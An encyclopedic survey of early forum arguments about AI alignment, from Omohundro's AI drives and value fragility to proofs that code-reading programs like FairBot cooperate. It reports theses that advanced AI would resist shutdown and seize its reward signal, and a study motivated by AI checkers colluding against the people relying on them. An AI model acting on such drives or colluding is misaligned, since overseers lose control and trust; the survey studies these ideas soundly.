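# Formal arguments from the early online debates about AI alignment, and which of them survived scrutiny

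## The forum arguments and what counts as surviving

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Researchers now work on it largely by experimenting on trained models, but many of the central worries about it are older than those models. Between about 2000 and 2018, a small group of people argued on a mailing list and a handful of blogs and forums about how a machine far more capable than a human would behave. Nobody could build such a machine, so they reasoned from decision theory (the mathematical study of choice) and from toy formalisms, which are simplified mathematical models or semi-formal arguments, each meant to capture one feature of the real problem.

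They concluded that such a machine would act as if it were maximizing a numerical score, that it would gather resources and resist shutdown with almost any goal, and that it would ruin anything of value its goal left out. These conclusions were influential. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the intellectual roots of AI safety research to writing on existential risk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a central figure in the forum debates. Mathematicians, philosophers and machine-learning researchers have since turned many of the arguments into theorems, counterexamples and experiments.

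### From SL4 to the Alignment Forum

SL4 ("Shock Level Four") was a mailing list about transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risk. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. A history on the LessWrong wiki dates Yudkowsky's creation of the list to "around 2001", but the timeline relies on the list's own archive. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began work in July 2000. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant remembers SL4 splitting off from an older list, Extropians, and a long dispute over whether artificial general intelligence would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. The participant came to agree with him, but adds that some people never did.

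According to the wiki, Yudkowsky grew frustrated with the reasoning on SL4, tried and failed to teach its members Bayes' theorem, and then worked on AI safety directly. When that went slowly, he turned to teaching rationality, hoping that more people would become able to help. This explains why claims about superintelligence appear among posts on probability, bias and other subjects.

The teaching happened on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Its early list of contributors included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hal Finney, Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman. In late 2008, Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues including Shulman and James Miller had a long debate on the blog about how suddenly AI might outgrow human control. Yudkowsky then used his own posts as the initial content for a new community site, LessWrong, in February 2009. According to LessWrong's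 *History of Less Wrong*, some of the site's first users came from SL4.

On 18 March 2015 MIRI opened a forum for mathematical work, announced in *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*. At about the same time, Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others were writing reference articles for Arbital, a site its founders imagined as a successor to Wikipedia. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the project ended in 2017. LessWrong had declined by then, and a full-time team relaunched it late that year. The same team built the AI Alignment Forum, which replaced the 2015 forum. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, it launched in beta on 10 July 2018 and officially on 29 October.

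None of these places had referees. Objections came from readers in the comments, often within hours. The readers of one 2008 post included Hanson, Vladimir Nesov and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind. Some arguments reached academic journals. Bostrom presented one of Yudkowsky's puzzles in *Pascal's mugging*, published in the philosophy journal *Analysis*, and credited the Overcoming Bias post in a footnote. But most arguments stayed within the online community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes a 2024 ethnography of that community by Ahmed and colleagues, who found close networks, shared jargon, a heavy reliance on reputation and a risk of intellectual monoculture. An argument can become standard in such a community without anyone having checked it line by line.

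### Why argue with small models

Soares argued for the method in *MIRI's Approach*. He proposed choosing research problems by asking which parts of the challenge would remain unsolved even in a much easier version. His example is a computer the size of Jupiter whose only task is to fill the universe with diamond, meaning carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. A program for this has to model the world, predict what each plan would do to it, and rank the predicted outcomes. With unlimited computing power, programmers know how to handle any task in which the environment returns a score. The machine can treat every possible program as a hypothesis about the environment, keep those that fit the observations, favour the simpler ones, and take the actions they predict will score highest. The environment returns no score for diamond, so the machine would have to identify carbon within its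 own model, and still identify it after better physics replaced atoms with protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares argued that nobody could write that program for any computer, so the obstacle was conceptual and faster hardware would not remove it.

He drew the parallel with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because each step in a calculating engine follows necessarily from the last and chess moves do not. Claude Shannon answered him in 1950 with a program that plays perfectly by searching the whole tree of legal moves. No computer could run it, and Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. But without the idea of a search tree, Poe could not have begun to write a practical chess program.

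Soares also doubted that testing would be enough. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit, and one design used the circuit board's tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Engineers testing the design in a simulation that left out radio would have noticed nothing wrong.

The Arbital essay *Unbounded analysis* adds more practical reasons. Defenders of a fully specified model can't reinterpret it to escape criticism. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealized reward-maximizing agent with unlimited computing power, mattered to the field because its equations were fixed. When critics pointed out that it would seize control of its own reward signal, nobody could reply that they had meant something else. More capable agents might also show fewer quirks of their particular algorithm, just as strong chess programs simply play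 good moves. Finally, the AI systems of the day were too weak to display the behaviour in question, since no running program could reason freely about rewriting itself. That last reason is now dated. According to a later annotation on the essay, its "current" algorithms are those of a decade ago.

The essay acknowledges that mistakes go uncaught because nobody can run the code, and that a result about an idealized agent may not carry over to a real one. A model can also leave out the problem it was meant to explain, and the essay treats a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign. For example, a model of how an agent could safely design its successor might assume that the agent can simulate the successor exactly. The successor must then be smaller than the agent, so the model no longer covers the hard question of how an agent can trust something at least as capable as itself.

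The chess parallel is weaker support than Soares took it to be. Shannon and the builders of Deep Blue were working on the same game, so a solution in principle was bound to be relevant to the solution in practice. Critics would later dispute whether an idealized agent and a trained neural network pose the same problem in that sense. His other precedents, Turing and Church on computation and Kolmogorov on probability, are successes chosen in hindsight.

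### The vocabulary of choice

The arguments share a few terms. A *preference* is a tendency to pick one thing over another. In an example from Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, someone who takes onion pizza when pineapple is also on offer prefers onion. A *lottery* is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Any choice with an uncertain outcome counts, so leaving home without an umbrella is a lottery between a dry walk and a wet one.

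A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how strongly an agent prefers them. Yudkowsky's tutorial *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes an agent for whom an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Doubling all the numbers, or adding ten to each, would not change any of the agent's choices, so the numbers have no meaning beyond the choices they describe. *Expected utility* is the average utility of a choice, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If the agent is offered a coin flip in exchange for an apple, and would get an orange for heads and three plums for tails, the flip's expected utility is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75. The apple is worth only 1, so the agent should accept.

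A *dominated strategy* is a plan that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about, and better in none. In the same tutorial, Alice starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and an orange, three fewer apples than if she had made no trades. We can tell that she did badly without knowing how she values apples against oranges.

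For choices that unfold over time the standard model is the *Markov decision process*. Picture a driver on the way home. Junctions are the states and turns are the actions, and where the driver ends up next depends, perhaps with some chance involved, only on the present junction and the turn taken there. The *reward function* gives each state or action a score, say minus one for every minute on the road. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state: straight on at the bridge, left at the church. Formally the model consists of states *s*, actions *a*, transition probabilities P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), a reward R(*s*) and usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later reward count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of R(*s*₀) + γR(*s*₁) + γ²R(*s*₂) + …

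The reward used to train a system can differ from the system's utility, which is what it acts to maximize, though the two are easy to confuse. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro drew a related distinction with a chess robot that keeps an internal register of games won. The robot can raise the number in the register without playing, but this helps it only if its utility is that number rather than winning games.

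### The arguments by date

Several of the arguments exist in more than one version. Omohundro presented his case in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) at the Singularity Summit, a public conference on advanced AI. Within three months he reworked it as *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) for the first academic conference on artificial general intelligence. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a transcript of the ten-minute version he gave there in March 2008. Before writing *Pascal's mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky discussed a variant of the puzzle with Nick Hay, Peter de Blanc and Marcello Herreshoff in the summer of 2006. His measure of optimization appeared first in *Optimization* (2008) and again six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power*. *Value is Fragile* came near the end of the same series of posts.

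| Date | Venue | Author | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007, posted online 5 October | Singularity Summit | Omohundro | Self-improving systems develop drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. |
| 19 October 2007 | Overcoming Bias | Yudkowsky | An agent that multiplies probabilities by stakes of unlimited size can let minute chances of vast outcomes decide everything it does. |
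| November 2007, published February 2008 | First AGI Conference | Omohundro | Advanced AI systems will approximate rational economic agents, protect their utility functions and defend themselves. |
| 13 September 2008 | Overcoming Bias | Yudkowsky | The power of a mind is measurable by how improbable an equally good result would be under random selection. |
| 13 September 2008 | Overcoming Bias | Yudkowsky | Powerful optimizers need not share the same preferences. |
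| 29 January 2009 | Overcoming Bias | Yudkowsky, *Value is Fragile* | A goal that omits even one component of human value could produce a future with almost nothing of worth in it. |
| About 2015–2017 | Arbital, after years of earlier work | *Unbounded analysis* | An agent that rewrites itself needs grounds for trusting a successor whose exact actions it cannot foresee. |
| 2017 | Arbital | Yudkowsky, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* | An agent that avoids dominated strategies must behave as if it maximized expected utility. |

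People in the same circle made three more arguments that belong with these. The first was that programs able to read each other's code could cooperate where ordinary players would betray one another. The second was that designers could adjust an agent's utility function to make it indifferent to shutdown. The third was that optimizing hard for a proxy (a measurable stand-in for what one really wants) tends to make the proxy stop tracking the real aim.

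### Four tests and four outcomes

These arguments use mathematics to support a prediction about machines. They can fail because the mathematics is wrong, the prediction is wrong, or the mathematics doesn't support the prediction.

The most basic test is whether an argument has a precise statement with a proof. Omohundro told his 2008 audience that, by the expected utility theorem, any agent must act as an expected-utility maximizer or else be open to exploitation. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has a proof, but it is conditional and does not involve exploitation. It applies if an agent's choices are complete (it ranks, or is indifferent between, any two options), transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), continuous in the probabilities, and unchanged when the same extra outcome is mixed into every gamble. The agent's choices then maximize the expected value of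 some utility function.

We also have to ask whether the intended argument justifies assuming the theorem's premises. Omohundro wanted to start with an agent that merely avoids losing resources for nothing. A theorem that assumes complete preferences cannot show that such an agent must have them, so a separate argument is needed.

A proof with acceptable premises may still not establish the claim about AI that people drew from it. Yudkowsky's tutorial imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who cares only about saving as many lives as his budget allows. Robert's spending will look as if he had put a consistent price on a life, but Yudkowsky adds that he need not have any such price in his head. Predicting what a machine will do next takes more than a description that fits what it has done. Two commenters showed this in the thread *What is human morals and metamorals?*, under *Value is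 Fragile*. Wei Dai described a program that picks A from A and B, picks B from B and C, and picks C from C and A, and said that no utility function could reproduce it. Tim Tyler replied that one could, if utility may depend on which pair is on offer. Wei Dai's claim is true of utilities over A, B and C alone. Tyler's wider version does fit the program, but it also lets every computable behaviour count as maximizing some utility function, so "it maximizes utility" no longer implies anything about resources or shutdown.

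The remaining test is whether trained systems behave as the argument predicts. For most of the period nobody could apply it.

An argument has *survived* if a precise version has a proof or an equally firm defence, its premises are available to the people making it, its conclusion is the one they drew, and any evidence from trained systems does not contradict it. It has *survived in a weaker form* if something true and relevant remains after adding an assumption, narrowing the class of agents, or replacing "will" with "can" or "tends to". It is *refuted* if a counterexample or a false premise breaks the inference and no known repair keeps the conclusion that made it interesting, although that conclusion may be true for other reasons. It is *undecided* if it has neither a proof nor a known counterexample, or if experimental results conflict.

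Different tests call for different kinds of evidence. A proof can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that a neural network meets those assumptions. A single counterexample disproves a claim about all agents, though a claim about most agents could still be true. Experiments provide evidence about behaviour, and sometimes about whether a premise is true of real systems, but each result comes from particular models in a particular set-up. An incident report establishes that something can happen outside the laboratory, but it is poor evidence of how often it happens, and usually of why. Historical documents show what people claimed and when, which keeps critics from attacking a version nobody held and defenders from quietly substituting a better one. They also show how influential a claim was, but that isn't evidence that it was true.

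Several of the other arguments depend on the orthogonality thesis. LessWrong's *Intro to AI Alignment* states it as the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal, so becoming smarter does not by itself give an agent better values. Soares's planner supports this, because one can change how it ranks outcomes without changing how it models and predicts. This works for any goal that someone can write into the ranking step, though the diamond example shows how few those were. A stronger reading of the thesis holds that intelligence has no bearing on what an agent ends up wanting. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) challenges that reading by describing a machine with reason to rewrite its own goals. In 2008, Omohundro had credited Shulman with a similar case, in which an agent may gain by giving itself a taste for retribution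 and letting its rivals see it. These cases don't contradict the weaker claim about which agents can exist, since an intelligent agent that has acquired a taste for revenge is still an intelligent agent with an unpleasant goal. But the weaker claim doesn't establish how likely a real training process is to produce any particular goal.

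## Proofs that programs can cooperate by reading each other's code

Between about 2009 and 2013, writers on LessWrong repeatedly asked whether a computer program should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it and its opponent read each other's source code before playing. The programs play only once, with no reputation at stake.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the following payoffs. If both players cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so the textbook conclusion is that rational players both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 2.

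The forum writers suspected that this conclusion fails for players who can read each other's code, and they proved it. They also suspected that the textbook theory of rational choice was wrong, which is still disputed.

### Programs that recognize their own code

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the case for cooperating in a single round to Anatol Rapoport, who argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate. Each can reason that the other is in the same position and will make the same choice. That leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better for both. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". Many decision theorists reject the argument because one player's choice doesn't change what the other does.

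The argument is firmer when players can read each other's source code. In the 1980s Ken Binmore suggested modelling players as computing machines that exchange their code before the game, although he still thought cooperation irrational. J. V. Howard (1988) and Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced the result in 2004 and defined the subject's central concept, *program equilibrium*, as a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

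Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium, because a player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1 point instead of 2. But the ability to read code does not guarantee cooperation. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since a program that always defects is a best reply to itself.

CliqueBot is fragile because it compares text. If one copy has an added comment or is translated into another programming language, the two programs defect against each other. Forum members devised a program that responds to what its opponent will do, regardless of how the opponent's code is written.

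### Löb's theorem and FairBot

The program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Its proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can prove statements about what a program will output and about what PA itself can prove.

FairBot easily finds a proof of cooperation when its opponent always cooperates. When its opponent always defects, no such proof exists, provided that PA proves only true statements. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, as the LessWrong contributor Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This result is much less obvious, because each copy must find a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself. When Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists,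 all of them at first either expected both copies to defect or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write PA ⊢ *A* for "PA proves *A*", and □*A* for the arithmetical sentence that a PA proof of *A* exists. Löb's theorem is then:

If PA ⊢ (□*A* → *A*), then PA ⊢ *A*.

In words, if PA can prove "if *A* has a proof, then *A*" for some sentence *A*, it can also prove *A*. PA can therefore prove "if *A* has a proof, then *A*" only for sentences that it proves anyway, even though its proofs are reliable. For example, let *A* be 0 = 1. If PA could prove that 0 = 1 has no proof, it could also prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

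The proof of Löb's theorem depends on self-reference. Assume that PA ⊢ (□*A* → *A*). A standard construction gives a sentence *ψ* that PA proves equivalent to □*ψ* → *A*, so *ψ* amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then *A*".

1. Suppose that *ψ* has a proof. PA can then also prove that *ψ* has a proof, since checking a proof is mechanical. Put these two proofs together and the result is a proof of *A*. PA can carry out this reasoning, so PA ⊢ (□*ψ* → □*A*).
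2. By assumption PA ⊢ (□*A* → *A*), so PA ⊢ (□*ψ* → *A*).
3. But □*ψ* → *A* is equivalent to *ψ*, so PA ⊢ *ψ*.
4. Now that *ψ* has a proof, PA can confirm it, so PA ⊢ □*ψ*. With step 2, this gives PA ⊢ *A*.

To apply the theorem, take two versions of FairBot, FB₁ and FB₂. Let *A* be the sentence "FB₁ cooperates with FB₂" and *B* the sentence "FB₂ cooperates with FB₁". Barasz and colleagues then need five lines:

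1. PA ⊢ (□*A* → *B*) ∧ (□*B* → *A*). This follows from the two programs' code. If a proof of *A* exists, FB₂ finds it and cooperates, and the same goes for FB₁ and *B*.
2. PA ⊢ (□*A* ∧ □*B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (□*A* ∧ □*B*). Anyone with a proof of "*A* and *B*" has a proof of each.
4. PA ⊢ □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*). This chains line 3 to line 2.
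5. PA ⊢ *A* ∧ *B*. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. A shorter version, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses, treats the two copies as a single program and applies Löb's theorem to it directly. The five lines avoid an endless regress because they refer only to whether a proof exists. People who expect a regress assume that a proof would have to follow the two searches step by step.

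Löb's theorem makes the action that the programs look for a proof of self-fulfilling, whether that action is cooperation or defection. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a mirror image of FairBot called CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), which defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though it sounds friendlier than FairBot. The proof is the same five lines with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged.

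### PrudentBot and the search for a best program

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 points when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues reject the view that this is decency, using the example of someone with a cold who must decide whether to go out and infect friends. The virus could in principle mutate and put its host in hospital, with a small chance of a full outbreak there, but it almost certainly won't. This is formally a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would go out to repay it.

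They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The second condition excludes opponents that would cooperate with anyone.

PrudentBot needs the stronger system to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA contains no proof of "DefectBot cooperates". Showing that no such proof exists requires the consistency of PA, since an inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, including this false one. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has it as an axiom. Once PA+1 has proved that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot and FairBot each cooperate if and only if PA proves that the other does, so the five-line argument applies again. It applies to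 two PrudentBots for the same reason.

The table shows the outcome of each pairing of the four programs. Each entry lists the action of the program on the left first (C for cooperate, D for defect).

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | D, D |
| PrudentBot | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, D |
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
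| DefectBot | D, D | D, D | D, C | D, D |

With Critch's payoffs, one game against each of the four programs earns PrudentBot 8 points, FairBot 7, DefectBot 6 and CooperateBot 4. But the ranking depends on which programs are playing. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues show that the problem is general for *modal agents*, programs whose actions depend only on what is provable about their opponents' behaviour. They prove that if two modal agents ever act differently against the same modal agent, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. So no modal agent does best against every opponent, and they found no weaker standard of "best" that was both achievable and informative.

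PrudentBot needs to check how its opponent behaves towards DefectBot. Suppose that a modal agent considers only how the opponent behaves towards the agent itself, and that PA proves the agent cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return, so the agent cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot and must cooperate with both.

These programs cooperate despite differences that would make CliqueBot defect. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use proof systems that contradict each other. A FairBot with the axiom that PA is inconsistent still cooperates with one with the axiom that PA is consistent, because the part the two systems share is enough for the argument.

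This tolerance has limits. A commenter on the forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent will cooperate. The program cooperates with itself, and no opponent can exploit it. But PrudentBot defects against it, because PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency to show that the program defects against DefectBot.

### Proof searches that have to stop

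Nobody could run FairBot as described so far, because it would search forever whenever no proof exists. Barasz and colleagues noted that logicians already had versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and that all the theorems in their own paper would carry over with the right parameters. Critch proved a theorem of the kind they needed.

Critch's FairBot*ₖ* examines every proof of up to *k* characters and defects unless one shows that the opponent will cooperate. The proof that Löb's theorem guarantees might be longer than *k* characters, in which case the program would never reach it. Critch considers statements *p*(*k*) that depend on the limit, such as "two copies of FairBot*ₖ* cooperate". He writes □*ₙ* for "has a proof of at most *n* characters". If the system proves that □*f*₍*ₖ*₎ *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for all *k*, and *f* grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of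 *k*, then the system proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* beyond some threshold. For FairBot*ₖ*, *f*(*k*) is *k*.

The theorem works because writing the number *k* in binary takes only about log *k* characters. A single proof of fixed length covers all values of *k* above the threshold, and applying it to one particular value adds roughly log *k* characters. For large *k* the total is far below *k*, so the search finds the proof.

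Critch's cooperation theorem also covers two different programs with different limits on proof length. They cooperate if both limits are large enough, each program cooperates whenever it finds a suitable proof about the other, and each allows longer proofs for opponents with long code. Critch did not calculate how large the limits must be. Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026) refers to a repaired version of the cooperation argument and lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem.

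### What the machine-checked proofs of 2026 settled

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, and several groups have now checked them in Lean, a language for writing proofs in which a small trusted program verifies every step. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) report Lean proofs of Gödel's two incompleteness theorems and of Solovay's theorem that the modal logic Barasz and colleagues used exactly describes PA's notion of provability. A. M. Berns's library *Formalized Agent Foundations* (2026) contains the modal agents themselves, with no limit on proof length. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers nine programs with limited proof searches. An automated system re-proved 40 of the 45 theorems about how pairs of these programs play.

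The most extensive of these efforts is *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026), which builds its proofs on Saitou and Noguchi's library. The team did this work because they worried that AI systems assigned to check one another might cooperate against the people relying on them. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean. Lean checks every proof, so readers don't need to trust the agents, but they do have to agree that ten basic definitions mean what they should.

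Duclaux and colleagues confirmed that two copies of FairBot*ₖ* cooperate for all large enough *k*. They also removed Critch and colleagues' assumption that a proof system can verify its own proofs with an amount of work proportional to their length. They proved that, for their system, the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the length, and that this is enough to guarantee cooperation.

Duclaux and colleagues also determined what happens when FairBot*ₖ*, which both papers rename DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), meets CUPOD with the same limit, a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. CUPOD's code is DUPOC's code with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use, exchanging the two words throughout a proof yields another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' searches therefore either both succeed or both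 fail, so the programs always take opposite actions. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates for every limit *k*, however small.

The argument depends on the proof system's axioms treating cooperation and defection the same way. It may not work in a system that codes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, because swapping the words there could make a valid proof invalid.

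Critch and colleagues were wrong about one of their own examples, a program called DIMCID that defects if it can prove the sentence "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects". They stated that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, but given a large enough limit on its proof search, it defects against everyone. If DIMCID finds a proof of the sentence, it defects. The "if" part is then false, which makes the whole sentence true whatever the opponent does. A proof of the sentence would therefore be enough to make it true, and by Löb's theorem the proof exists.

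Duclaux and colleagues consider twelve programs, which make 78 pairs, counting each program against itself. They determined the outcome for 69. The other nine depend on a proof that some search has failed. For example, one of the twelve defects against CUPOD and cooperates with every other program. When it meets DUPOC, it searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, finds none, and so cooperates. DUPOC cooperates in return only if it can prove within *k* characters that the other program's *k*-character search fails. Because an inconsistent system would prove anything, this amounts to showing that the system has no proof of a contradiction in about *k* characters or fewer. Logicians do not know whether such a short proof exists. Both programs cooperate if it does, but otherwise DUPOC defects while its opponent cooperates.

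PrudentBot has the same problem. With unlimited searches, it could use PA+1 to prove that a search in PA fails, but a program with limited searches can only be given a longer search instead. When both of PrudentBot's searches have the same limit *k*, nobody knows whether it cooperates with itself or with FairBot*ₖ*. Barasz and colleagues were therefore too confident in saying that all their theorems would carry over, although the theorems might still hold for a PrudentBot with a longer second search.

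### Simulation and partial access

A program could run its opponent's code instead of proving things about it. Two programs that do this will simulate each other forever unless something stops them. Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that a program should cooperate with some small probability *ε*, and otherwise simulate its opponent and copy the result. Each level of simulation then has a chance *ε* of ending the chain, so a chain has 1/*ε* levels on average. Every chain ends in cooperation, so two such programs always cooperate.

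This program needs no logic and is easy to build. But DefectBot can exploit it with probability *ε*, whereas no opponent can exploit FairBot. With Critch's payoffs, defecting against it earns 1 + 2*ε* points on average and cooperating earns 2, so cooperating earns more as long as *ε* is below one half. Oesterheld argued that simulation also takes less computation than proof. Critch and colleagues reply that a proof search can be faster if it first tries the hypotheses most likely to cut such loops short. Neither approach is better in every respect, and because both work, the cooperation result depends less on the peculiarities of Löb's theorem.

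Both approaches assume that each program sees exactly the code it will face. Duclaux and colleagues showed that if players can change what their programs do without changing anything the opponent can see, program equilibria produce only the outcomes of the ordinary game, and cooperation disappears. They also tested eight programs that receive only probabilities about which opponent they face. In one set of experiments, a program cooperated if it was at least 80% likely to be facing an opponent it would cooperate with. Mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome when this information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 48%. The exact figure depends on the choice of programs, but in any version of the model, an agent that can hide its real behaviour from inspection removes the basis for cooperation.

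Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, and answered "in a word, no, not yet". They considered the reliable exchange of code the most artificial part of the setup, followed by the enormous computations.

### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

The work on FairBot drew on attempts to replace the standard theories of rational choice. These attempts were motivated by Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the problem, a very reliable predictor offers a player two boxes, and the player can take both or only the opaque one. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. By the time the player chooses, the predictor has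 already made its prediction and left.

*Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by its effects. The player's choice can't affect what is already in the box, and whatever is there, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. So the theory recommends taking both, and its followers usually leave with $1,000. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates an action by what it is evidence of. Taking one box is excellent evidence that the box is full, so the theory recommends taking one. Now suppose that a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. In the standard version of this case, evidential decision theory advises against smoking because it is evidence of having the gene, even though abstaining doesn't change anyone's genes.

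LessWrong writers wanted a decision theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky outlined *timeless decision theory* in 2009. An agent following it chooses as if it were determining the output of the abstract computation behind its decision, wherever that computation runs. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem ran an accurate model of the player, it ran the same computation.

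In the same year Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory*, under which an agent chooses the policy that is best according to its initial beliefs and sticks to it, instead of choosing single actions based on what it has observed. Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging puzzle shows the difference. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks the player for $100. On heads, it pays the player $10,000, but only if the player would have paid on tails. A timeless agent that sees tails refuses, because it has nothing left to gain. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

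Yudkowsky and Soares combined these ideas in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent that follows this theory chooses the output of its decision function that would lead to the best result. Formally, it picks the action *a* that maximizes expected utility given do(FDT(*x*) = *a*), where *x* is the agent's situation. The "do" means setting the function's output to *a* and working out the consequences, including those for other systems that compute the same function.

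In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, setting the decision function's output to "one box" also makes that the likely prediction. Taking one box then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1 million = $990,000, and taking two has an expected value of 0.01 × $1 million + $1,000 = $11,000. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, both players must make the same move, so each gets 2 points for cooperating or 1 for defecting, and the functional agent cooperates. Against CooperateBot it defects, because CooperateBot's move doesn't depend on the agent's decision function.

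### Does the cooperation theorem support the new theories?

Critch argues that FairBot challenges causal decision theory. When two FairBots run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their answers simultaneously, neither answer affects the other. From a causal point of view, the second program could apparently do better by printing "defect" while the first still prints "cooperate". But that combination is logically impossible, since FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. In Critch's view, the second program cannot treat its decision as independent of the first program's.

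A program that reasons causally at the moment of play does badly against FairBot. It reads FairBot's code, concludes that its own output has no effect on FairBot's, and defects. FairBot then finds no proof that the program will cooperate, so it defects as well.

The argument doesn't show that causal decision theory gives bad advice to the person who submits the program. The opponent reads the code, so that person's choice affects what the opponent does. Someone who follows causal decision theory and expects to meet FairBot would submit another FairBot, to get 2 points instead of 1. Tennenholtz's definition of program equilibrium relies on the same ordinary reasoning. So the theorem about FairBot is compatible with every theory in the dispute and doesn't depend on functional decision theory being right.

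The disagreement is about whether it is rational for an agent to take the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance, even if it did not or could not make that commitment.

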